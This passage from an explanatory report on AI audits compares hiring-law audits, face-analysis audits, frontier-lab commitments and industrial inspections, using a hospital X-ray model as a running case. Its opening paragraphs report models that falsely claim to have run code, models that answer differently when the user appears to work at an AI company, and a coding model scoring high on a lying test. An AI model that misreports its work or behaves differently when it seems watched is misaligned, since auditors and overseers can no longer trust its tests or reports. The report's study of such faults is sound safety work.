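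Kane and colleagues then gave each model a little extra training on open examples of the fault, changing only a small share of its parameters. The faulty models learned the behaviour faster than the clean ones, as if earlier training had already partly taught it. The method also worked on a fault that arose by accident in a publicly available model, whose output sometimes included false claims to have run code. An auditor still has to guess which fault to look for, and nobody has yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

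A developer can also prepare for an audit, so auditors should keep some test cases that no developer has seen and replace them after each use. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise calls for protection against gaming.

Language models can behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by the research group Transluce, which gave leading models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they are becoming harder to detect because newer models no longer mention in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user, as older ones sometimes did. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples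 of ordinary use do not help to anticipate new problems. Auditors can use such samples to check whether a model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the tests, but they still need deliberate tests for dangers that have not yet come up.

The hospital's radiologists will probably be more careful while the auditors are in the room, so records from the months before the auditors arrived are better evidence of normal practice. The auditors' presence does not affect the model's output, because the model receives only an image and no information about who sent it.

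### When an audit expires

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The hospital's auditors could set these expiry conditions:

| Finding | What ends it | What to do then |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for each subgroup | A new model version, a new flagging threshold or a new type of X-ray machine | Repeat the tests on unseen images |
| Radiologists catch the model's errors | A new version, a heavier workload or many new staff | Repeat the 60-image test |
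| Managers respond to reports | A change of manager, or an unanswered report of serious harm | Trace a new sample of reports |
| All findings | One year, or a death in which the model may have played a part | Carry out a new audit |

Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them, such as a gradual shift in the kinds of patients who arrive, so the hospital also needs a warning signal. It sees about 17 undrained collapsed lungs a month and, at a miss rate of 30%, should expect the model to miss about five. It could call in the auditors whenever the model misses nine or more in a month. If the miss rate stayed at 30%, chance alone would trigger this about once every two years. If the rate rose to 50%, the chance would be about even each month, so the hospital would probably find out within a month or two. This works only if radiologists catch and report the misses, which is another reason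 to trace their reports.

A developer that replaces its model every few weeks may release a new version before the auditors finish auditing the old one. The auditors can instead review how the developer decides when a version is ready for release, and run hidden automated tests on every version. The previous version's audit should not cover a version that fails these tests.

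## What audits have changed in practice

An audit may find faults that nobody fixes, and fixing them may not make people safer. The audit at the hospital has taken place, and a named manager now answers the radiologists' reports of missed collapsed lungs. It is much harder to tell whether fewer patients come to harm. The model misses about 60 undrained cases a year, and chance alone would typically move the yearly count by about eight either way. If the audit led to changes that cut the misses by 10%, or six a year, nobody could detect the drop in one hospital's records.

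Researchers need hundreds of organisations to measure an effect of that size, and should preferably choose at random which ones to audit. The best experiments of this kind come from pollution control and workplace safety. The evidence on AI mostly concerns whether audits take place and whether companies then fix their products.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. Employers who use such a tool must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use it.

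The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the share of that group the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and under the city's guidance employers need not act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

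*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how 155 students searched in the autumn of 2023 for audits by 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Each employer decides whether the law covers its own hiring, and an outsider cannot tell which employers should have published an audit. The compliance rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. It could be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all 391 employers, to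 100%, if it covered only the 18 that published audits. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law had an effect in that case, but it reduces discrimination only if the people who now make those decisions are fairer than the software.

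Employers with bad results have a reason to keep them private. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with a low ratio would help the plaintiff. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, and auditors told them that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. *Auditing Work* concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

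### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts an audit in the 53%, so this figure conflicts less with the earlier count than it appears to.

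Some of the audits could not have detected a difference between groups. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which would give similar results for every group whatever the tool did.

Missing data are a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate *r* must lie in the range

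$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le r \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower limit is the value if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit is the value if they all belong to the group and it selected them. If 50 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 40/150 (27%) to 90/150 (60%). Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, so the reader can learn very little from the reported 0.8.

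Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants could actually be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

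### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and it received very few. A rejected applicant is unlikely to know that software was involved, let alone that an audit is missing.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. It also reports that when the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the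 department did not consistently use its arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations in the Comptroller's audit, including staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has since become much more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and that in September it reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. None of the recent cases the law firm lists was brought under Local Law 144.

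Two changes to the law would make enforcement easier. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that reduces an applicant to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give that result. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want employers to send every audit to a central public collection. A missing audit would then be evidence of a violation, and employers could no longer quietly replace an old report with a new one.

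### Naming companies in public

Audits have led to repairs in face analysis. In May 2017 the study Gender Shades tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. The study used pictures of members of parliament, balanced by sex and skin tone, and needed only the access that any customer had. All three products did far worse on darker-skinned women than on the group they handled best.

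The researchers privately sent the companies the results in December 2017, with the company names left out, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two companies took about 190 days. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. The companies had not seen the pictures in the meantime.

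| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

*Actionable Auditing* also tested Amazon and Kairos, two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.7% and Kairos's was 6.6%, similar to the named companies' rates a year earlier. On darker-skinned women, the error rates were 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos.

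This suggests that public naming made the difference, but the comparison is weak. The five companies were not randomly assigned, and there are no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too. Better evidence is that three competitors released new versions within about seven months of the warning, and that the improvement was greatest for the group the audit had highlighted.

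A product that makes fewer errors does not necessarily cause less harm. It is better for people it would otherwise have misclassified, but customers may also use it more widely, including for purposes such as police surveillance, where accuracy is not the only concern.

### Reviews of frontier developers

Outside reviewers have had less success with the developers of the most capable models. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, checks whether these companies follow their own published safety rules. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes four cases from 2025 and early 2026:

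| Developer | What reviewers found | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, apparently without all the safeguards its rules required | The wording of the rules was ambiguous |
| Google | It released a much stronger version of Gemini 3 Deep Think without publishing a new risk evaluation | Earlier evaluations applied, and it had also done additional ones |
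| xAI | It released a coding model that scored 71.9% on a test of lying, a week after setting a limit of 50% | The limit did not apply to a coding model |
| Anthropic | It dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds | It could not commit itself alone while competitors pressed ahead |

Gallagher reports no case in which the company withdrew the model or restored the promise. Two outside analysts concluded that the wording of OpenAI's rules was clear, but no independent body had the authority to settle the question before the release. xAI's next model to attract attention scored 49%, just inside the limit. The score may reflect a real repair, or xAI may have worked on the model until it passed.

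Reviewers can get more information when a company cooperates, as METR did when OpenAI supplied fuller records of the Hugging Face incident. Those records fixed problems in the investigation, which was necessary but far from sufficient to make the agents safer.

Repeated public grading has not produced steady improvement either. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. Of the eight companies also graded in winter 2025, one received a higher grade than before, four received lower grades and three received the same grade. The new edition added two measures, on safety incidents and military use, so the grades are not strictly comparable.

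The experts credited Anthropic with committing to use third-party auditors. They recommended an independent audit for Google DeepMind and some way of auditing Meta's safety framework. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some faults have persisted after reviews identified them. OpenAI's outside testers were already finishing too late in 2025, and the 2026 index still recommends that the company assess the risks of broad internal use before that use begins.

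Face analysis was probably an easier case, because the fault could be measured, more varied training data could reduce it, and fixing it gave companies a better product to sell. A pause, by contrast, lets competitors get ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original rules, wrote that the rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays would feel some of the same pressure.

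### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of removing that pressure. The state required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different arrangement, run with the state regulator.

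Researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new audit system, while the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the audits, other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The researchers measured true emissions at plants under both systems.

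Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A large share of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors.

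The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, a modest amount, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. This fits the way the regulator worked. It reserved its heaviest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations, so mainly the plants far over the limit risked those penalties if their reports were truthful.

Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment, without the repeat measurements, might get a much smaller benefit.

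### Workplace inspections in California

The clearest evidence that examining an organisation can reduce harm to people comes from California, where the workplace safety agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

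Injury rates at the inspected businesses fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or drove companies out of business. The inspectors were government officials who could order repairs and impose fines, so the result is evidence for inspections with legal force, and much weaker evidence for reports that a company commissions and may ignore.

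More inspections do not always help. In another Gujarat experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues had the regulator make extra inspections at randomly chosen plants, and compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits mostly found violations too small for the regulator to act on. Its officers had been better than random selection at finding the worst polluters, which were the plants it was prepared to punish.

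### How far these results apply to AI

Hospitals that use diagnostic models resemble the factories in that there are many of them, their errors are frequent enough to count, and health authorities can order changes. A health service could assign auditors to hospitals at random, pay them centrally and see whether missed diagnoses fell. Checking the auditors would in one way be easier than it was in Gujarat, because a second auditor can run the same images through an identical copy of the model. Factory emissions vary from day to day, so two honest readings can differ.

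The effect of audits is harder to measure at frontier developers. There are too few of them for an experiment of this kind, and few auditors have the skills to assess them. The catastrophes that people most want to prevent are also too rare to count before and after an audit. Researchers would have to measure something that comes earlier, such as how many serious faults a developer repairs before release, and hope that it predicts the risk of catastrophe.

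The new American audit rules let companies choose their auditors, as Gujarat's old system did, so banning fees that depend on the result will probably not be enough to make auditors report honestly.

### Are audits only rituals?

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes auditing as a "ritual of verification", in which organisations learn to keep the records that auditors want to see, and auditors come to examine those records instead of the work itself. An audit of a hiring tool that uses random scores fits this description closely. So does the old system in Gujarat, where plants paid for reports, the regulator filed them, and the numbers were often false.

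Mökander sees some value even in the ritual of auditing, because regular and open procedures can help parties with competing interests trust each other. But trust is useful only when audit reports are mostly true, and people who lived near the plants in Gujarat would have been wrong to trust the reports there.

The better reply to Power is that audits become rituals because of how people set them up. In Gujarat, auditors reported much more accurately once they no longer depended on the plants and knew that somebody might check their work. In California, inspections by officials with the power to fine were followed by fewer injuries. Under New York's law, by contrast, employers choose the auditor, hardly anyone checks the reports, and no result obliges the employer to act.

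Power's argument is harder to answer where there is no agreed standard. The plants in Gujarat had to meet a legal limit for smoke that they had not written themselves. Gallagher points out that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner set of safety rules to comply with California law, and that an auditor would probably find that the company complies with them. Better incentives for auditors would not help, because an honest and independent auditor would reach the same conclusion. Someone other than the company would have to set the standard, as an independent board does for American accounting.

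Repeat checks also work only for things a second person can measure. The hospital could ask another radiologist to reread a tenth of the auditors' images without telling the auditors which ones, or plant known faults for the auditors to find. It can't check the auditors' opinion of its managers this way.

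## Choosing between a procedure and a designed-in safeguard

The hospital's audit found that two children's X-rays had reached a model meant for adults. The hospital could train its radiographers not to send children's X-rays to the model, or have the software check each patient's date of birth and block those images. Most safety engineers would choose the software check, because the standard rankings of safeguards put procedures near the bottom.

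### Two rankings of safeguards

Occupational safety uses a ranking called the hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency CDC, lists five levels. The best option is elimination, such as no longer using a toxic chemical. Next is substitution, such as printing with plant-based inks instead of solvent-based ones. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, come third and keep a remaining hazard away from workers. Administrative controls come fourth and change how people work, such as through training, job rotation or rest breaks. Protective equipment, such as gloves, comes last. Audits and data specifications would also count as administrative controls.

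The chemical industry has a similar ranking with four levels. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, illustrates all four with a lawn mower, and the hospital has equivalents for its problem with children's X-rays:

| Strategy | Lawn mower | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent: remove or shrink the hazard | A string trimmer, which has no blade | A model that works as well on children as on adults |
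| Passive: contain the hazard without sensors or moving parts | A deck that covers the blade | No connection between the children's ward and the model |
| Active: detect a dangerous state and respond | A switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go | Software that checks the date of birth and blocks the image |
| Procedural: rely on people | An operator trained to wear steel-toed shoes | Radiographers trained not to send the image |

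These levels overlap with Möller and Hansson's four categories. A reaction vessel built to withstand more pressure than the reaction can produce has a safety reserve, and Hendershot counts this as passive. Many safe-fail devices are active.

### Why procedures rank last

Controls in the top three levels of the hierarchy need little from the people they protect, while administrative controls take continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Even if the hospital's staff carried out a step correctly for 99.9% of X-rays, an excellent record, they would still get it wrong about 20 times a year. No one can permanently stop people from forgetting things. Software fails too, but usually in the same way each time, so a fault normally stays fixed once someone has found and fixed it. For example, a date-of-birth check might let through every image with no date recorded until someone corrects the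 check.

Procedures also decay. Trained staff leave, workloads grow, and somebody skips a step that seems unnecessary. Usually nothing happens, so skipping it becomes normal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A few engineers had warned repeatedly about launching in temperatures below the rockets' design range, but NASA and its contractor were under pressure to launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of such dangers the "normalization of deviance". Uber's supervisors let a procedure decay in much the same way, seldom watching the videos of their operators.

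Organisations still rely on procedures because they are quick to introduce. According to the CDC, elimination and substitution may be simplest and cheapest while a process is in development, and can be the hardest to add later. Engineering controls can cost more at first but tend to cost less to run. A hospital that has already bought a model can write a new rule in an afternoon, but changing the model may take months and need the manufacturer's help.

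### Evidence from workplaces

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviews 100 studies and is the broadest test of the ranking. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, particularly when nobody at the workplace had to decide whether to use them. Safety training alone was ineffective. Programmes that combined several measures across an organisation had moderate to strong effects, especially if they included engineering controls.

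The review's evidence is stronger for the top of the ranking than for the bottom. Dyreborg and colleagues found too little evidence to judge administrative controls and only limited evidence on audits and certification. They rated 38 of the 120 evaluations as high quality, and their search for studies ended in July 2015. One of the better trials randomly assigned Ontario manufacturers to a visit from a safety consultant (600 firms), an inspection (619) or neither (934). It found no effect on injuries from either visit. The trial tested visits rather than fines, and the firms left alone may have improved because they feared an inspection, which would have hidden part of the benefit.

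Needle-stick injuries allow a more direct comparison, because hospitals have tried both staff training and safer equipment against the same hazard. Tarigan, Cifuentes and colleagues (2015), in *Prevention of Needle-Stick Injuries in Healthcare Facilities*, pooled 17 studies, two of which tested more than one approach:

| Measure | Studies | Fall in injuries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training | 6 | 34% | 11% to 50% |
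| Safer needles and disposal containers | 5 | 49% | 36% to 60% |
| Both | 8 | 62% | 50% to 72% |

The order matches the hierarchy, but the intervals for training and equipment overlap. Only one study was a randomised trial. The rest compared injuries before and after a change, so other improvements at the same hospitals may account for part of the decrease. Results also varied much more between studies for training than for equipment, probably in part because the courses differed so much.

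Training still added something where hospitals had introduced safer needles. After training, the injury rate was 0.66 of its earlier level, and after new equipment it was 0.51. If each measure worked equally well with or without the other, the two together would leave

$$0.66 \times 0.51 \approx 0.34$$

of the injuries, a fall of 66%. The measured fall was 62%, so there is little sign that either measure made the other redundant.

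### What hospitals do after an accident

Hospitals mostly choose measures from the bottom of the ranking. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) examined 760 recommendations from 214 investigations of serious incidents at Hong Kong's public hospitals. On a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 18 recommendations (2%) were strong, 116 (15%) were medium and 626 (82%) were weak. Training and education accounted for 466 (61%). A typical report blamed a lapse of attention and recommended reminding staff to be careful.

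These figures show what hospitals choose, but they can't show whether the strong measures worked better, because the reviewers rated each recommendation by its type and did not measure what happened to patients afterwards.

*Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) found the same pattern in British hospitals that had looked for hazards before any accident. Of the 42 measures they planned, 35 were administrative. But Liberati and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy may be wrong for healthcare. It puts a lecture and a realistic team simulation in the same category, although their effects can be very different. It also doesn't account for how well a measure suits its hazard. If people make a mistake because they don't know how to do something, teaching them may work better than new equipment.

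This is a good objection to ranking measures by their labels. A course built on the hospital model's real errors should do more than a general talk about AI. The scale used in Hong Kong already rates one-off training as weak but simulation training with refreshers as medium, the same rating it gives audits and checklists. Liberati and colleagues didn't measure outcomes either, so their study gives no reason to prefer a procedure when a workable design change is available.

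Hendershot writes that the order holds "usually (but not always)", because a change that removes one hazard can create another. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced toxic and flammable refrigerants with chlorofluorocarbons, which later turned out to damage the environment. The first car air bags, which are active devices, killed some small passengers in crashes they would otherwise have survived. The hospital could make a similar mistake by lowering the score at which its model raises a flag. The model would miss fewer collapsed lungs but raise more false alarms, and radiologists might start to ignore the flags.

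### Accuracy signals in the interface

No trial has directly compared staff training with a designed-in safeguard for AI advice. The closest is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), from the team that ran the 2025 trial of planted errors with trained physicians in Pakistan. It tested whether a change to the screen would help such physicians. Like the earlier trial, it used six written cases and optional advice, now from ChatGPT-5.1, but this time all 72 physicians received advice with serious deliberate errors in three of the cases.

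Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw the advice alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a rating and a coloured light for each case. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models each produced a confidence score for the advice, and the software averaged the scores. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

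Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused among physicians in the 2025 trial, although the participants and the version of ChatGPT were different. The score covers all six cases, so it would have been lower if the signals had made physicians reject good advice. Without separate results for the flawed and correct cases, it is unclear how many more errors they caught.

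The trial shows that a change to the interface can help people who have already had training. It can't show that signals work better than training, because every participant had at least ten hours of it. It also doesn't show which part of the display helped, since the same physicians saw both the general accuracy figure and the light.

The signals may also work less well in ordinary use. Qazi and colleagues planted the errors, and other language models may detect planted errors more easily than errors that models make naturally. One of the three models that rated the advice was GPT-5.1, from the same family as the model that gave it. If all three had learned the same falsehood, the light could be green when the advice was wrong. The advice was also wrong in half of the cases, so physicians had frequent reason to look at the light, and they might stop looking if it was nearly always green.

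A coloured light is also a fairly weak designed-in safeguard. It comes on automatically, but protects the patient only if the physician responds to it. Warnings and labels rank as weak on the scale used in Hong Kong. A stronger design would withhold doubtful advice, as the reject option does.

### Staff training and a better model

The hospital sees 200 collapsed lungs without a drain each year, and its model misses 60 of them. Suppose the radiologists, who read every image, catch half of those 60, which leaves 30 that nobody notices. The hospital could train the radiologists to search unflagged images more carefully, or have the developers retrain the model with more undrained cases. If *s* is the model's sensitivity for these cases and *c* is the share of its misses that radiologists catch, the number of unnoticed cases is

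$$200 \times (1-s) \times (1-c)$$

Suppose staff training raises *c* from 50% to 60%, and retraining the model raises *s* from 70% to 90%:

| What the hospital does | Missed by the model | Caught by radiologists | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Trains the staff | 60 | 60% | 24 |
| Retrains the model | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Does both | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Does both, but the remaining images are harder | 20 | 30% | 14 |

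With these numbers, retraining the model does far more good than training the staff. But that result depends on the sizes of the two improvements, which are invented. If a hospital's developers could raise sensitivity only to 75%, and the course raised the share of the model's misses that radiologists caught from 50% to 60%, retraining would leave 25 cases unnoticed and the course would leave 24.

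The table leaves out audits because an audit doesn't itself catch any collapsed lungs. The hospital might learn from an audit that the model misses 30% of undrained cases, but 30 cases a year will still go unnoticed until someone changes the model or the way people work. If retraining would cut that number to 10, each month's delay after the audit leaves one or two more patients with an unnoticed collapsed lung.

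### Common-cause failure

The last row of the table is the most realistic. The figure of 60% is an average over all the images the model used to miss, and some of those were easier than others. Suppose 40 of the 60 showed the air fairly clearly and 20 showed it only faintly. Trained radiologists might catch 75% of the clear ones and 30% of the faint ones:

$$40 \times 75\% + 20 \times 30\% = 36$$

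That is 60% of the total. Retraining would probably teach the model to find the clear ones first, so the 20 it still misses would be the faint ones. Radiologists would catch only 6 of these, leaving 14 missed by both.

Untrained radiologists would also do worse on the faint images. If they caught 25% of them, retraining the model alone would leave 15 unnoticed cases. Staff training would then save one more patient a year, compared with six before the model improved. Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. The model used to miss an undrained case about once in 330 X-rays, and after retraining would do so once in 1,000.

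In a common-cause failure, a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the radiologists' gives the rate at which both miss a collapsed lung only if the radiologists' rate is measured on images that the model misses. A radiologist who catches 90% of collapsed lungs overall may catch far fewer in those images. One common cause is air that shows only faintly on the image, and another is a patient lying down, which makes the air hard for anyone to see. The training data can be a third, because if radiologists overlooked the same faint cases when they labelled the images, the model learned to classify those lungs as healthy.

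Engineers therefore want barriers to be independent of one another. Hansson gives the example of Sweden's plan for nuclear waste, in which a copper canister sits in a layer of clay deep in the rock. If the canister fails for a reason nobody foresaw, the clay and the rock should still hold the waste. His unsinkable ship should likewise keep its lifeboats, because a better early barrier is no reason to drop a later one. The hospital should therefore keep having radiologists read unflagged images, however good its new model is.

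The hospital can make its two safeguards more independent. Radiologists could record their own reading before they see the model's output, so that a missing flag can't influence them. For faint cases, a different source of information would help more than a second look at the same image. A patient who is still short of breath after a clear X-ray could have a CT scan, which may show air that neither the radiologist nor the model could detect on the X-ray.

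### When a data specification becomes part of the design

A data specification is a procedural safeguard while people are using it to choose data. But its effects can outlast the procedure, because the choice of training data affects the finished model wherever it runs. For example, if the hospital's specification requires enough X-rays of healthy lungs with drains, the model will be less likely to treat a drain as a sign of a collapsed lung, and staff won't have to remember the problem each time the model reads an X-ray.

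This durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. A developer can monitor a model that runs on its own servers, but users can strip the safety filters from a downloaded copy. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from mid-training, a stage after the initial training on general text, and from the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, but kept the general programming material.

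These measures modestly reduced the model's hacking ability. It scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version trained without them scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Its failure rate doubled, but it could still do most of what the unfiltered version could. It was also still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33% according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

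Filtering has worked better against knowledge of biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text with such material filtered out. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous text, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so a model with a search tool might look it up. In a smaller experiment Anthropic published the same year, filtering out material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons reduced a model's above-chance score on hazardous questions by about a third.

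The experiments used different models and tests, so their percentages aren't comparable. The results probably differ because much of what is needed to make a biological weapon is specialised knowledge found in a limited set of documents, whereas hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that can find a flaw in order to repair it can already do much of what an attacker does.

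Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how easily someone could restore the missing ability by training the downloaded model on hacking material. Finding out would require another test, which is a procedural safeguard. Checking the filter for mistakes before training is also a procedural safeguard, and it matters because removing the wrong documents affects the model as permanently as removing the right ones.

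### Safe components in an unsafe system

One argument against relying on designed-in safeguards is that people have to choose, check and maintain them. Somebody has to decide that the software should check dates of birth, test that check on records with no date, and make sure the next update doesn't switch it off. If these procedures fail, the safeguard may fail without anyone noticing. A hospital that has stopped training its radiographers to look out for children's X-rays would then have no protection.

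Kroll and colleagues go further, arguing that safety is a property of the whole system, including its staff, managers and incentives, and that every component can work as intended while the system does harm. One of their examples is a model that American health organisations used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's healthcare costs as a substitute for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. The developers were concerned about bias but did not see that using costs as the label would cause it.

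That example supports careful data specification, since the fault lay in what the label was supposed to measure. But Kroll and colleagues are just as critical of procedures that stand alone. They call model-focused audits and documentation "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", because hardly anyone has studied whether these make a system safer. In their view, documents help only when people use them to make decisions, and a mass of irrelevant ones can be worse than none.

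Most AI audits can fairly be called "unvalidated", but the word is too harsh for audits in general, given the results from Gujarat's factories and California's workplaces. Many of the remedies Kroll and colleagues prefer, such as a better safety culture, also lack good evidence from AI companies. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the link between diverse teams and safety needs more study, and that it is not yet known whether their favoured method of analysis will work for AI.

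The engineer Nancy Leveson developed this method, called STAMP, for complex systems. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what information the controller gets back. At the hospital, a manager can switch the model off, but needs reports of missed cases to know when to do so. The 12 unanswered reports in the audit are a break in this loop of control and feedback, and improving the model would not repair it.

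Kroll and colleagues accept the hierarchy of controls. They agree that the best response to a hazard is to redesign the system so that the hazard can't arise, which also makes the system simpler. Adding a filter or an inspector makes it more complicated and can create new ways to fail.

They also suggest that, to make procedures hold under pressure, an organisation should agree in advance which warnings will be decisive. Silicon Valley Bank did the opposite. When a stress test by its risk department showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later. Large internet companies do better with an error budget, a fixed amount of failure that a service may have in a given period. Once a team has used it up, new launches stop. Managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately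 difficult and they have to explain it afterwards.

### Which hazards a procedure can carry alone

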